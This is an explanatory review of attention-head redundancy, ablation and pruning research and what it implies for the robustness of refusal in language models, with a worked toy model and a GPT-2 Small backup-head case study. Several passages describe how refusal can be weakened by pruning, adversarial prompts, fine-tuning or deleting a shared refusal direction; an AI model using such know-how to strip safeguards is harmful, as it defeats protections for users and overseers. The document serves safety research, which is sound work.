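# Redundant attention heads and the robustness of safety behaviour in language models

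## Attention heads, ablation and the meanings of redundancy

A large language model produces text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Nearly all such models are transformers, which consist of stacked layers where many small units called attention heads work in parallel. Researchers can switch off a head in a trained model and see how the model's answers change. Often they change little, sometimes because the head did not contribute to the task and sometimes because other parts of the network make up for the loss.

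The difference matters to both interpretability and safety researchers. Interpretability researchers want to know which parts of a model produce a given behaviour, and one of their main methods is to remove parts. If something else compensates for a missing part, that part looks unimportant when it isn't. Safety researchers want to know whether the same backup capacity protects a model's refusals of harmful requests from someone who prunes the model, tricks it, retrains it or edits its internals. "Redundancy" and "robustness" each have at least four meanings here, and an experiment that tests one may not test the others.

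### From the residual stream to output scores

The model turns each input token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers in small models and sometimes tens of thousands in large ones. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes what happens next, and interpretability researchers have widely adopted its account. Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream, that starts as the token's own vector and passes through all the layers. Each layer reads the stream, computes a result from it and adds that result back. No layer overwrites the stream, so a later layer can erase something only by adding its negative.

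Each layer has attention heads followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads carry information between positions. A head gives every token up to the current one a weight, takes the weighted average of what it reads at those positions, and adds a transformed version of that average to the stream at the current position. The MLP is a small network that handles one position at a time and adds its own output to the stream. The standard formula for attention stacks the heads' outputs and multiplies them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this equals running each head separately and summing the results.

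After the last layer, the stream at a position is therefore a plain sum:

final stream = token's initial vector + all attention-head outputs + all MLP outputs

The model rescales this vector to a standard size and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A final function turns the logits into probabilities. In *The Hydra Effect*, a Google DeepMind study, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) point out that each logit is also a sum, with one term per component, if the rescaling factor is held fixed. A researcher can therefore say that a particular head added 0.5 to the score of the word "John". Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so many experiments report a logit difference, the score of the right answer minus the score of a chosen wrong one.

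### Circuits and ablation

A circuit is a small set of connected components that together cause a particular behaviour. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe the two usual tests. A circuit is necessary if removing it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if the circuit alone reproduces it. Neither test shows that the circuit is specific to that behaviour. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks in five models. When the units were heads and whole MLP layers, removing another task's circuit hurt a task almost as much as removing its own. The gap was 0.7 percentage points of accuracy with one extraction method and 5.4 with another. The two methods' circuits for the same task also overlapped less than the circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks. If removing a head stops refusals, that alone doesn't justify calling it a refusal head,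 because it may do general work that refusal needs.

"Removing" here means ablation. While the model runs, the researcher replaces a component's output with some other value and lets the computation continue; the weights stay as they were. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define the common choices of replacement:

- zero ablation uses a vector of zeros;
- mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of inputs;
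- resample ablation uses the output that the component produced on another input, drawn at random.

None of these methods deletes a head's output cleanly. Zero is an arbitrary value, and if a head's output is never close to zero, setting it to zero can put later layers in a state that never arose in training. Means and resampled values stay closer to normal, but as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, they delete only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. This can hide a head's role in refusal. Suppose a head adds 1 unit towards refusal on every harmful request and nothing on harmless ones. Its average over a set of harmful requests is also 1, so mean ablation with that set changes nothing and the head appears to have no effect. If half the set is harmless, the average drops to 0.5 and an effect appears.

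Li and Janson distinguish deletion, where later components lose information they need, from what they call spoofing, where the replacement value feeds them false or incoherent information. To see how much spoofing the usual methods involve, they searched for the constant replacement that does the least damage. They tested GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, on choosing the right name to finish a sentence about one person giving something to another. For the median component, the least harmful constant did 11.1% of the damage of zero ablation, 33.0% of the damage of mean ablation and 17.7% of the damage of resample ablation, so most of the damage measured by the usual methods came from spoofing. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) goes further and treats all three replacements as pushes of uncontrolled size along a scale, none of which truly removes the component.

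### Direct effect and total effect

A head can support an answer by raising its score directly or by supplying something that later components use. The direct effect is the amount the head's own output adds to the score with everything after the head held fixed, so it covers only the first of these. Researchers find the total effect by ablating the head, letting all later components recompute, and measuring how much the score changes.

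Suppose a head adds 1 to the score of the right answer, and a later head, reading that output, adds another 0.5. The first head's direct effect is 1 and its total effect is 1.5. McGrath and colleagues expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect in general, because ablating a layer removes its own contribution and may break later parts that depend on it. In their 7-billion-parameter model, the total effect was smaller for most prompts and layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the example of a head whose direct effect is 0.5 but whose ablation lowers the score by only 0.2. Later components have restored the other 0.3, which is called self-repair.

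The expectation assumes that later components build on what earlier ones write, but some partly cancel it. If a later component subtracts 0.4 whenever the head adds 1, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the total effect is 0.6 while the direct effect is 1. A total effect below the direct effect can therefore come from cancellation as well as from another component replacing the head.

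### Refusal and how developers train it in

A model refuses when it declines a request, typically with a stock apology. Developers add this behaviour after the main training on text. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI does this. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate ideal answers to example requests. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training reinforces those that get high grades. For o3 and earlier models, the grade on safety-related requests depended on whether the model had correctly refused. With GPT-5, OpenAI changed the grade to the product of a safety score and a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1. A harmless partial answer can therefore score higher than a flat refusal, which makes counting refusals a coarse measure of such a model's safety.

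A model can learn basic refusal from little data. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a training mix with about 5% refusal examples is often enough for the model to respond safely to roughly 95% of toxic prompts.

The grades and example answers used in training concern only the model's outputs. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, point out that ordinary training does not constrain how refusal works inside the model, so redundancy is not guaranteed. The internal arrangement does depend on the training method. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, used three methods to train the same base models to refuse: imitation, imitation of answers that begin with written reasoning about safety, and preference optimisation, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The table gives the harmful-compliance rate,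 the share of harmful requests that a model answers, on a standard set of 420 prompts.

| Model | Before refusal training | Imitation | Imitation with reasoning | Preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.5% | 34.3% | 6.7% | 1.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.1% | 31.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3% | 7.4% | 4.3% | 3.8% |

Nguyen and colleagues then swapped internal activations between harmful and harmless prompts to find which components drove refusal. In Gemma, plain imitation and preference optimisation both left the effect spread fairly evenly over the tested components, while training on reasoning left it uneven and dominated by MLP layers. In Llama, training on reasoning concentrated most of the effect in a single MLP layer, and preference optimisation spread it over many. The distribution therefore depends on both the training method and the base model. The comparison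 is imperfect because the preference runs used about 11,000 prompts and the others 20,000.

### Four meanings of redundancy

If ablating a head doesn't change a behaviour, the simplest explanation is that the head never contributed to it. Such idle heads are redundant in the sense of surplus, and having a hundred of them makes a model no safer, because they cannot take over the function of other heads. A model may keep working after heavy pruning only because the pruned heads were idle.

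Ablating a head can have little effect because a duplicate does the same work at the same time. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, borrows an example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle together, and either rock would have broken it. The bottle would still have broken without one of the throws, so if a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, neither throw was a cause. Ablating heads one at a time has the same problem. As Kadem and Zheng (2026) explain in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, removing either of two duplicate components has a small effect, but removing both has a large one. Strict duplicates may be rare, though. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous duplicates in a large language model.

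Backups, by contrast, matter only after another component is removed. For example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it first, but Billy's would have broken it if she had not thrown. Mueller puts the backup heads found in language models in this class, and expects them to be easier to find than duplicates because researchers can ablate the heads they already know and look for others whose importance has grown.

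A function can also be spread over many heads, none of which could perform it alone. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines heads in vision-language models that promote the answer a model remembers from training when the picture shows something else. Qwen-VL 7B had 21 such heads, and in 85.5% of the examples where ablating the whole group changed the answer, ablating any single head did not. In PaliGemma 3B, by contrast, one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. Even where the effect was widely shared, ablating one head still reduced the remembered answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 points. Measuring scores therefore reveals the contributions of individual heads that counting changed answers would miss.

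Biologists make another distinction, independent of the one between duplicates and backups. They reserve "redundancy" for identical parts and say "degeneracy" when different structures do the same job. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, an article on the immune system, illustrates this with a boat that has twin engines and a boat that has sails and oars. Both boats have a spare means of propulsion, but the twin engines share the same weaknesses, so bad fuel stops them both. *Degeneracy*, a paper on robustness in living systems, adds that identical copies protect only against a very specific type of variation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) applies the idea to transformers, and distinguishes compensation after an ablation from the fact that more than one circuit can account for a behaviour.

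### A toy model with eight heads

A numerical example helps distinguish these cases. In a hypothetical model, eight heads each write 1 unit towards refusal when a harmful request comes in, and the model refuses if the sum exceeds 4.5. With all eight heads intact, the sum is 8. The model still refuses after losing any three heads, which leaves 5, but fails to refuse after losing any four, which leaves 4.

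In a concentrated version, one head writes 6 units and the other seven write 2 between them. The total with all heads intact is again 8, so the two versions behave the same on ordinary requests. Removing the large head leaves 2 units and the model stops refusing, whereas it still refuses with the 6 units left after removing all seven small heads.

The first version is protected because it has a margin of 3.5 units and no single head supplies more than 1. Spreading the contribution over eight heads is not enough by itself, since with a threshold of 7.5 every one of the same heads would be needed and the behaviour would be fragile.

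The toy model also shows a problem with a common test for redundancy. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) calls non-additive effects the signature of redundancy, meaning that removing components together has a different effect from the sum of removing each one alone. In the toy model, each of the eight equal heads adds exactly 1 to the underlying sum, so removing four lowers it by 4. The effect on refusal still looks strongly non-additive, because the model refuses when any one head is removed but complies when four are removed together. Since a threshold is enough to produce this pattern, a study that only counts refusals cannot distinguish backup heads from heads that each contribute a small share of the total.

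The model is crude in that its heads do not react to one another, so each head's total effect equals its direct effect. A backup would be a ninth head that writes nothing until another head stops writing.

### Four kinds of robustness

Pruning and ablation test robustness to the removal of parts. Robustness to adversarial prompts is different because the attacker leaves the model intact and words the input so that its components compute something else. Robustness to fine-tuning concerns further training, which can shift every weight in the model at once, with or without malicious intent. *TamperBench* (2026), a suite of tests for safeguards, includes both deliberate training on harmful data and training on harmless data as a stand-in for accidental damage. A fourth kind is robustness to the removal of a shared signal. If all eight heads write along the same direction in the residual stream,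 an intervention that deletes this direction cancels all of them, and the same would be true of any number of heads.

| What happens | Eight equal heads | One large head, seven small |
|---|---|---|
| Three heads go, chosen at random | 5: refuses | refuses in 5 cases out of 8 |
| The largest head goes | 7: refuses | 2: complies |
| A prompt halves every head's output | 4: complies | 4: complies |
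| Fine-tuning raises the threshold to 8.5 | 8: complies | 8: complies |
| Someone deletes the shared direction | 0: complies | 0: complies |

The two versions differ only in how they respond to losing heads. Real models could well behave better than this, but that needs to be tested experimentally. For instance, fine-tuning might take longer to weaken eight heads than one, and the eight heads might not all write along the same direction.

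Experiments also show that a model can be robust in one way but not another. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested models whose developers had filtered the training text to keep out knowledge useful for biological weapons. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such material, but not fine-tuning combined with supplying the relevant text in the prompt. In other respects, the kinds of robustness are linked. Coalson and Hong found that six families of adversarial prompt all weakened the same internal refusal signal, by as much as 83%. Although these models had other signals related to refusal, deleting that one was enough to make them comply with harmful requests much more often.

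## Pruning experiments: how many heads a trained model can lose

The first transformers, built in 2017 for machine translation, had eight attention heads in each layer and translated better than a model of the same size with one. In 2019, two groups working at the same time tested whether a trained model needs all its heads. Both found that they could remove many heads with little loss in performance, and researchers have cited the results ever since as evidence that transformers are redundant. But the experiments measured different things, because one group removed heads from a finished model while the other kept training the model as it removed them.

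Both groups studied translation models with an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. These models have three kinds of attention: within the source sentence, within the translation so far, and from the translation back to the source (encoder-decoder attention). The groups scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

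### Removing heads from a finished model

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) pruned heads from two trained models. One translated English to French and had six layers, with 16 heads per layer for each of three kinds of attention, 288 heads in all. The other was BERT, a Google model that reads text but does not generate it, which they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It had 12 layers of 12 heads.

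The first experiment zeroed one head at a time in a translation model that scored 36.05 BLEU when intact. Of the model's 96 encoder heads, only eight changed the score by a statistically significant amount when removed, and in four of those cases the score rose. The largest loss was 0.53 BLEU. Some of the other 88 heads may still have contributed to the intact model, either because they had duplicates or backups or because their contributions were too small for the test to detect.

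Michel and colleagues next removed all but the best head from one layer at a time, leaving the other layers intact. BERT's accuracy did not fall significantly for any of its 12 layers. Most layers of the translation model could also be reduced to one head without a large loss, but doing this to the last layer of encoder-decoder attention lowered the model's score by 13.56 BLEU, more than a third. These results look better than they should because the researchers chose the best head using the same data as the final score. When they chose it on separate data, reducing a layer to one head significantly changed the translation model's score for half of its layers.

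Removing heads from all layers together needs a ranking, since nobody can try every combination. Michel and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a mask ξ, equal to 1 in the intact model and 0 after removal, and defined the head's importance as

importance of head h = average over inputs of |∂L/∂ξ_h|

where L is the loss, the model's error on an input. The derivative measures how fast the error changes as the head's output begins to shrink. The absolute value matters because a head that helps on some inputs and hurts on others could otherwise average out to zero. The score is cheap, since one forward and one backward pass through the model cover every head. It is also only a straight-line estimate from the intact model, so it misses any reaction of other heads to a full removal.

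They then removed heads from the bottom of the ranking in steps of 10%. The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads and BERT about 40% (roughly 58 heads in each) without noticeable harm. Performance fell sharply beyond that point. BERT models fine-tuned for other tasks could lose 50% or 60%. Ranking heads by the measured effect of removing each one alone worked less well than ranking them by the gradient score, which suggests that the effects of single removals poorly predict the effect of removing many heads together.

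The model still scored around 30 BLEU after losing 80% of the heads in either encoder or decoder self-attention, but pruning more than 60% of the encoder-decoder heads ruined its performance. Tolerance for pruning developed during training. In a smaller German-to-English model, after one or two passes over the training data, quality fell in proportion to the share of heads removed. From the tenth pass on, the model kept 85–90% of its score with up to 40% of its heads removed.

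### Training a model to use fewer heads

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, started from a trained model and continued training it with a penalty on the number of heads in use. They multiplied each head's output by a gate g between 0 and 1, the same for every sentence. Counting the open gates directly would give gradient-based training nothing to work with, because the count jumps from one whole number to the next. They therefore made each gate random during training, with some probability of being exactly 0, and minimised

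translation loss + λ × (sum over heads of the probability that g is not 0)

A larger λ closes more gates. Nearly every gate ended up fully open or fully closed, so the researchers could drop the closed heads and run the rest as an ordinary transformer.

Their main experiment pruned the 48 encoder heads of an English-to-Russian model. On WMT, a standard collection of translated text, the model stayed within 0.15 BLEU of its full score with ten heads left. On film and television subtitles, it lost only 0.25 BLEU with four heads left. The last heads pruned had recognisable functions: some attended to the neighbouring word, some linked words in a grammatical relation such as verb and object, and one attended to the rarest words in the sentence.

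Because the encoder's weights kept changing during pruning, these figures measure how few heads it can learn to work with, not how many spare heads it had to begin with. Voita and colleagues saw functions move between heads as the number of heads shrank, and heads that had tracked neighbouring words started to track grammar as well. They froze the decoder so that functions could not move there too.

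| Experiment | Heads at the start | Heads removed | Further training | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michel and colleagues, translation | 288 | about 58 | no | not noticeable |
| Michel and colleagues, BERT | 144 | about 58 | no | not noticeable |
| Voita and colleagues, encoder only, WMT | 48 | 38 | yes | 0.15 BLEU |
| Voita and colleagues, encoder only, subtitles | 48 | 44 | yes | 0.25 BLEU |
| Voita and colleagues, all attention, WMT | 144 | 69 | yes | none |
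| Voita and colleagues, all attention, WMT | 144 | 118 | yes | 0.7 BLEU |

A head that a trained model can lose may still have been useful during training. Voita and colleagues trained models from scratch with only the heads left after pruning, and these models did worse than the pruned ones. With 26 heads, the pruned model scored 28.90 and the model trained from scratch scored 28.41.

In a later review, Kadem and Zheng blur these distinctions by citing both studies for "massive redundancy" and for the claim that a majority of heads can be removed without catastrophic loss. Michel and colleagues did find that most heads can be removed individually, but they concluded that "the majority of heads must remain" when heads are removed together. The review also lists heads that attend to neighbouring words among the least important in Voita and colleagues' study, but that study ranked them among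 the most important.

Neither experiment shows whether the missing heads were idle or whether self-repair made up for their loss.

### Redundant for one measure, needed for another

Pruning studies call a head redundant when removing it does little harm to some score, so which heads count as redundant depends on the score. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, pruned GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019 with 1,200 heads. Like Voita and colleagues, they learned a gate for each head, but they froze the model's other weights so the remaining heads could not learn new functions. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

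Removing 729 selected heads improved perplexity from 10.08 to 9.16. Removing the same number at random raised it to 146.82, so the choice of heads mattered a great deal. The improvement may partly reflect a better fit to Wikipedia's style, because the researchers chose the gates using other text from the same collection.

The same 729 heads were not redundant for reproducing training data. Given the first 32 tokens of a passage, the unpruned model could continue the next 32 word for word for 5,540 passages from its training data. After pruning it could do so for 473, a fall of 91.5%. The fall was 94% for 16-token passages and 77% for 50-token ones. Pruning guided by a different benchmark, LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, removed 558 heads, not all of them among the 729, and cut the 32-token count by about 80%.

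Word-for-word recall is a strict test, since one wrong token fails the whole passage. If errors at different positions were independent, a model that still chose the memorised token 92.6% of the time would complete only 8.5% of 32-token passages, the share that survived pruning. Much of the memory may therefore remain in the pruned model. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro warn that other prompting methods might still extract the text.

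A head can also be dispensable for one kind of question but not for another. Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025), in *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*, zeroed individual heads in four models and tested them on 500 mathematics problems. In one small model specialised for mathematics, removing one head raised accuracy on counting and probability by 16%. Removing another, in the first layer, brought accuracy close to zero. The gains are probably overestimates, because the researchers picked the best of many single-head removals within small categories of questions, and some would look good by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the collapse. A model can depend on a few heads even when the average effect of removing a head is close to zero.

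### Heads that attend to the first token

One explanation for why so many heads can be removed is how attention assigns weights. The softmax function makes each head's weights over earlier tokens add up to 1. When nothing in a sentence is relevant to a head, its weight still has to go somewhere, and in many models it goes to the first token, often a marker that opens every text and has no meaning of its own. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. The vector the head reads there is often close to zero, in which case the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

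*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) gives a theoretical version of this account. In its simplified model, the input contains a fixed number of hidden features, and about one head per feature is enough. The other heads can be removed without much loss if the remaining output is scaled up to compensate. With ordinary softmax, the surplus heads attend to irrelevant tokens and add noise. A modified softmax that lets the weights add up to less than 1 reduces this noise.

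In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) scored each head in current open models by the average weight it places on the first token. They then removed heads one at a time and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. In Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, removing a high-scoring head hardly changed accuracy, while removing a low-scoring head had more varied effects and sometimes lowered it. Most of the high-scoring heads were in the deeper layers, which may explain why earlier studies found those layers easier to prune.

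They then pruned by this score without retraining. At a pruning ratio of 12.5%, average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests barely changed, but the models did worse when they had to write out an answer. The table compares the eight-test average with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that require a worked solution.

| Model | Multiple choice, intact | Multiple choice, pruned | GSM8K, intact | GSM8K, pruned |
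|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 64.8% | 64.1% | 39.2% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.9% | 64.3% | 86.1% | 31.7% |

Multiple-choice scores alone would suggest that the pruned parts of Qwen did nothing. The difference between multiple-choice and worked-solution results may be partly due to answer length. A multiple-choice question needs one good prediction, while a worked solution needs many in a row, so small errors can accumulate.

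Attention to the first token also misses many inactive heads. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 ways of identifying them in 14 models. For each method, it measured the largest share of heads that could be zeroed while MMLU accuracy stayed within 1% of the original. On average, this share was 4.6% for first-token attention and 12.2% for the best alternative for each model. The most reliable sign of an inactive head was a small output compared with other heads in the same layer. In one OLMo-2 model, first-token attention identified 1.5% of heads, while output size identified 19.5%.

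Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose the heads afresh for every input, so these percentages do not describe a fixed group of useless heads. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) documents a head in Llama-2-7B that is idle on Wikipedia text, where it attends mainly to the first token, but active on computer code from GitHub. Pruning the model based on Wikipedia alone would remove a head that it uses for code. Similarly, a head that looks idle on a benchmark of ordinary text might be active on harmful requests, which are rare or absent in such a benchmark.

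### What pruning for speed does to refusal

Developers usually prune a model to make it smaller or faster and don't intend to change its safety. An attacker can instead prune the weights that refusal depends on, which is a separate threat. Most of the evidence on refusal concerns units other than heads, such as whole layers or individual weights, so it bears more on redundancy in general than on spare heads.

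Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four chat models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters, choosing the layers whose output differed least from their input. They tested each model on 100 unsafe prompts and 100 harmless ones. The models refused between 66% and 97% of the unsafe prompts before pruning, and between 29% and 51% afterwards.

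Pruning damaged mathematics and function calling, where a model has to fill in a software command correctly, more than it damaged refusal. Scores on both fell to between 0% and 7% of their original values. The pruned models were badly damaged overall, and some of the lost refusals may have been garbled text without a recognisable refusal phrase. Dhoka and colleagues did not judge whether the answers to unsafe prompts were actually harmful.

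They then briefly retrained the pruned models on data that included harmful requests paired with the original model's responses. They measured safety as the average of the refusal rate on unsafe prompts and the answer rate on harmless ones. With a million tokens divided equally among six kinds of data, the safety score returned to 96–104% of its original value, while mathematics reached only 15–38%. Refusal was therefore comparatively easy to restore when the data contained examples of it, which is consistent with how little data models need to learn basic refusal.

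The outcome was different when a retraining mix contained no safety data. The original Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones, while the retrained version refused 50% and 6%. Its average safety score was still 99% of the original's, because the gain on harmless prompts offset the loss on unsafe ones. A developer who checked only the average would miss that the refusal rate on unsafe prompts had almost halved.

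Pruning can also make a model refuse too much. *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (2026) examines models that control household devices and should decline impossible commands. Two heavily pruned models still declined 86.8% and 99.9% of such commands, but one of them also rejected four out of five valid commands. These refusals concern feasibility rather than harm, but in both cases a high refusal rate on bad requests is weak evidence of robustness without the refusal rate on good ones.

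If pruning for speed removes parts that refusal depends on, protecting those parts should help. Patel, Gervacio and colleagues tested this in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025). For each batch of prompts, their method chooses which channels (single coordinates of a layer's internal vectors) to skip. Before the full computation, it does a small trial run and compares the model's activity with stored averages from harmful and harmless prompts. If the activity is closer to the harmful average, the method keeps the channels most active on harmful prompts and prunes others instead.

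Patel and colleagues pruned 30% of the eligible channels in Llama-2-7B and report a refusal rate of 0.57 with protection, 0.38 for the same kind of pruning without protection, and 0.32 for random pruning. They also report the false acceptance rate, which is how often a model fails to refuse when it should. In their text this rate is 0.216 with protection and 0.353 without, but in their results table it is 0.254 and 0.313, a gap less than half as large. Protection lowers the rate in both versions, but many failures remain. The comparison treats the unpruned model as perfect by definition, so it hides any harmful request that the original model already answered. The experiment also doesn't show what happens with prompts designed to look harmless in the trial run.

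Pruning can also strengthen refusal. *Pruning for Protection* (2024) reports that pruned versions of Llama-2 Chat and Vicuna resisted adversarial prompts better than the originals and scored about the same on standard benchmarks. Benchmark scores are therefore a poor guide to how pruning affects refusal, since they can stay much the same whether it gets weaker or stronger.

Even an unchanged refusal rate can be misleading. In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) removed half the weights from two chat models with a common method that usually avoids severe losses on ordinary tests. Which weights it keeps depends partly on the model's activity on a sample of text. The table shows how often the models complied with 100 harmful requests, first in plain form and then with adversarial text added.

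| Model and requests | Unpruned | Pruned, ordinary sample | Pruned, sample of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, plain | 16% | 17% | 17% |
| Llama-2-7B, adversarial | 9% | 24% | 13% |
| Llama-3-8B, plain | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B, adversarial | 1% | 13% | 4% |

After pruning, Llama-2 seemed to keep everything it needed to refuse plain requests, but its harmful-compliance rate more than doubled under adversarial prompts. These two tests used different prompt formats, so only figures within a row are comparable. Pruning spared more of what refusal depends on when the sample consisted of harmful requests that the model had refused.

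The toy model with eight equal heads shows how a loss can stay hidden in this way. After losing three heads, it still refuses every plain request, with 5 units against a threshold of 4.5. Now suppose an adversarial prompt weakens every head's output by 15%. The intact model drops from 8 units to 6.8 and refuses, but the pruned one drops from 5 to 4.25 and complies. Pruning has removed most of the safety margin without changing the refusal rate on plain requests. Capability scores reflect that margin even less, since they measure other behaviours, so a model that keeps them after pruning may have little or no margin left.

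## Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

Pruning experiments measure how well a model works after losing heads, but not what the remaining heads do differently. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) provided the first detailed evidence on this in *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of how GPT-2 Small completes one kind of sentence. They found three heads that seemed to supply the answer, but when they removed all three, the model answered almost as well as before.

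In indirect object identification, the model must complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once, here "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated sentences by filling 15 templates with common first names, places and objects. They measured the logit difference, which in this example is the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

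### How the model picks the right name

GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, and Wang and colleagues placed 26 of them in the circuit. They worked backwards from the output. To test a head's direct influence on the answer, they replaced its output with the one it produces when three unrelated names fill the same sentence. They held all other heads fixed, so the change could reach the scores only through the residual stream and the MLPs. Once they had found the heads that directly influence the answer, they used the same technique, called path patching, to find the heads that influence those, and so on.

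The computation starts at the second "John", where several heads detect the repetition. Three duplicate token heads attend to the first "John". Two earlier heads copy information about the first "John" to the token after it, and four induction heads attend to that token. Both groups of detecting heads produce a signal about where the repeated name first occurred.

Four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes later heads attend less to "John". The signal has two parts, the position of the name and the name itself. Wang and colleagues inverted or scrambled each part and found that

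logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

where each term is +1 if that part of the signal is intact and −1 if it is inverted, and the name term is 0 if the name is random. With both parts inverted, the logit difference was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

Three name mover heads then produce the answer. They copy the names they attend to, and since the S-inhibition heads have steered their attention away from "John", they mostly copy "Mary". To check the copying, Wang and colleagues simulated each head attending fully to a single name. In over 95% of cases, that name was among the five tokens the head promoted most, compared with under 20% for an average head.

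Two negative heads also attend to "Mary" but lower its score. Wang and colleagues guessed that this hedging protects the model from large errors when its prediction is wrong.

### Removing all three name movers

Wang and colleagues mean-ablated the three name mover heads, replacing their outputs with averages from sentences with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only about 5%. When they repeated the path patching on the ablated model, heads that had contributed little before were now the main contributors. They named eight of these backup name mover heads.

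Two groups repeated the removal. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026), which presents a method for finding backups, set the three heads to zero and measured a drop of 0.28 from 2.57. *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge et al., 2026), which presents a software toolkit for such experiments, used mean ablation and measured a slight rise.

| Study | Replacement | Intact | Name movers removed | Change |
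|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | mean | 3.56 | about 3.4 | −5% |
| Gong and colleagues | zero | 2.57 | 2.29 | −11% |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | mean | 3.484 | 3.520 | +1% |

The studies agree on the main point, that removing the three name movers reduces performance only slightly. Bayat Makou and colleagues also patched heads one at a time and found that the same five had the strongest effects. Patching the three name movers lowered the logit difference most, and patching the two negative heads raised it most.

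### Why the figures differ

Some of the variation comes from the test sentences. Gong and colleagues used a single template, and the intact model's score on it was a point below the average over Wang and colleagues' 15 templates. Wording can have an even larger effect. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that mentioned "Mary" again, the logit difference fell to 1.23 and the model chose "John" 23% of the time. With an extra mention of "John" instead, the logit difference was 3.64.

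Self-repair also varies from prompt to prompt. Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in another model and found that later components restored little of the same head's direct effect on some tokens and more than the full effect on others. When they restore more than was lost, the score rises after the ablation. The average change in score can therefore be slightly negative on one set of sentences and slightly positive on another.

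The kind of ablation matters too. Zero ablation removes everything a head writes, while Wang and colleagues replace the head's output with an average, which still indicates that the head is outputting a name but not which one.

Ablation can also shorten the residual stream vector, in which case the rescaling before the output scores enlarges whatever is left. This can restore part of a score without any other head changing its behaviour. Rushing and Nanda tested this on one head of a small model, using the tokens where the head contributed most. The rescaling enlarged the remaining contributions on all of these tokens with zero ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 90.66% with resample ablation. Rescaling is not the main explanation in GPT-2 Small, though. When Gong and colleagues fixed it at its values in the intact model, removing the name movers still made the backup heads more important,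 by about 80% as much as when the rescaling was free to change.

Mean ablation can also favour one of the names on some sentences. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* compares a head's average output with its outputs on two versions of a sentence, one with the names swapped. A neutral replacement would lie halfway between the two outputs, while one outside the range between them favours one of the names. For the two name movers in layer 9, the average lay about halfway for the typical pair, but it fell outside the range for 8% of pairs with one head and 40% with the other.

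The three studies differ in their sentences and their ablations, so their figures can't show how much each difference affects the results. The 1% rise is too small to suggest that name movers hinder the model. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude only that the result does not show that the heads are necessary.

### Which heads make up the loss

Gong and colleagues measured what each group of heads adds directly to the logit difference, before and after removing the name movers. The "everything else" row in this table is the remainder, and the columns may not add up exactly because of rounding.

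| Part of the model | Intact | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backup heads | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads, including the two negative heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Everything else | +0.26 | +0.22 |
| Total | 2.57 | 2.29 |

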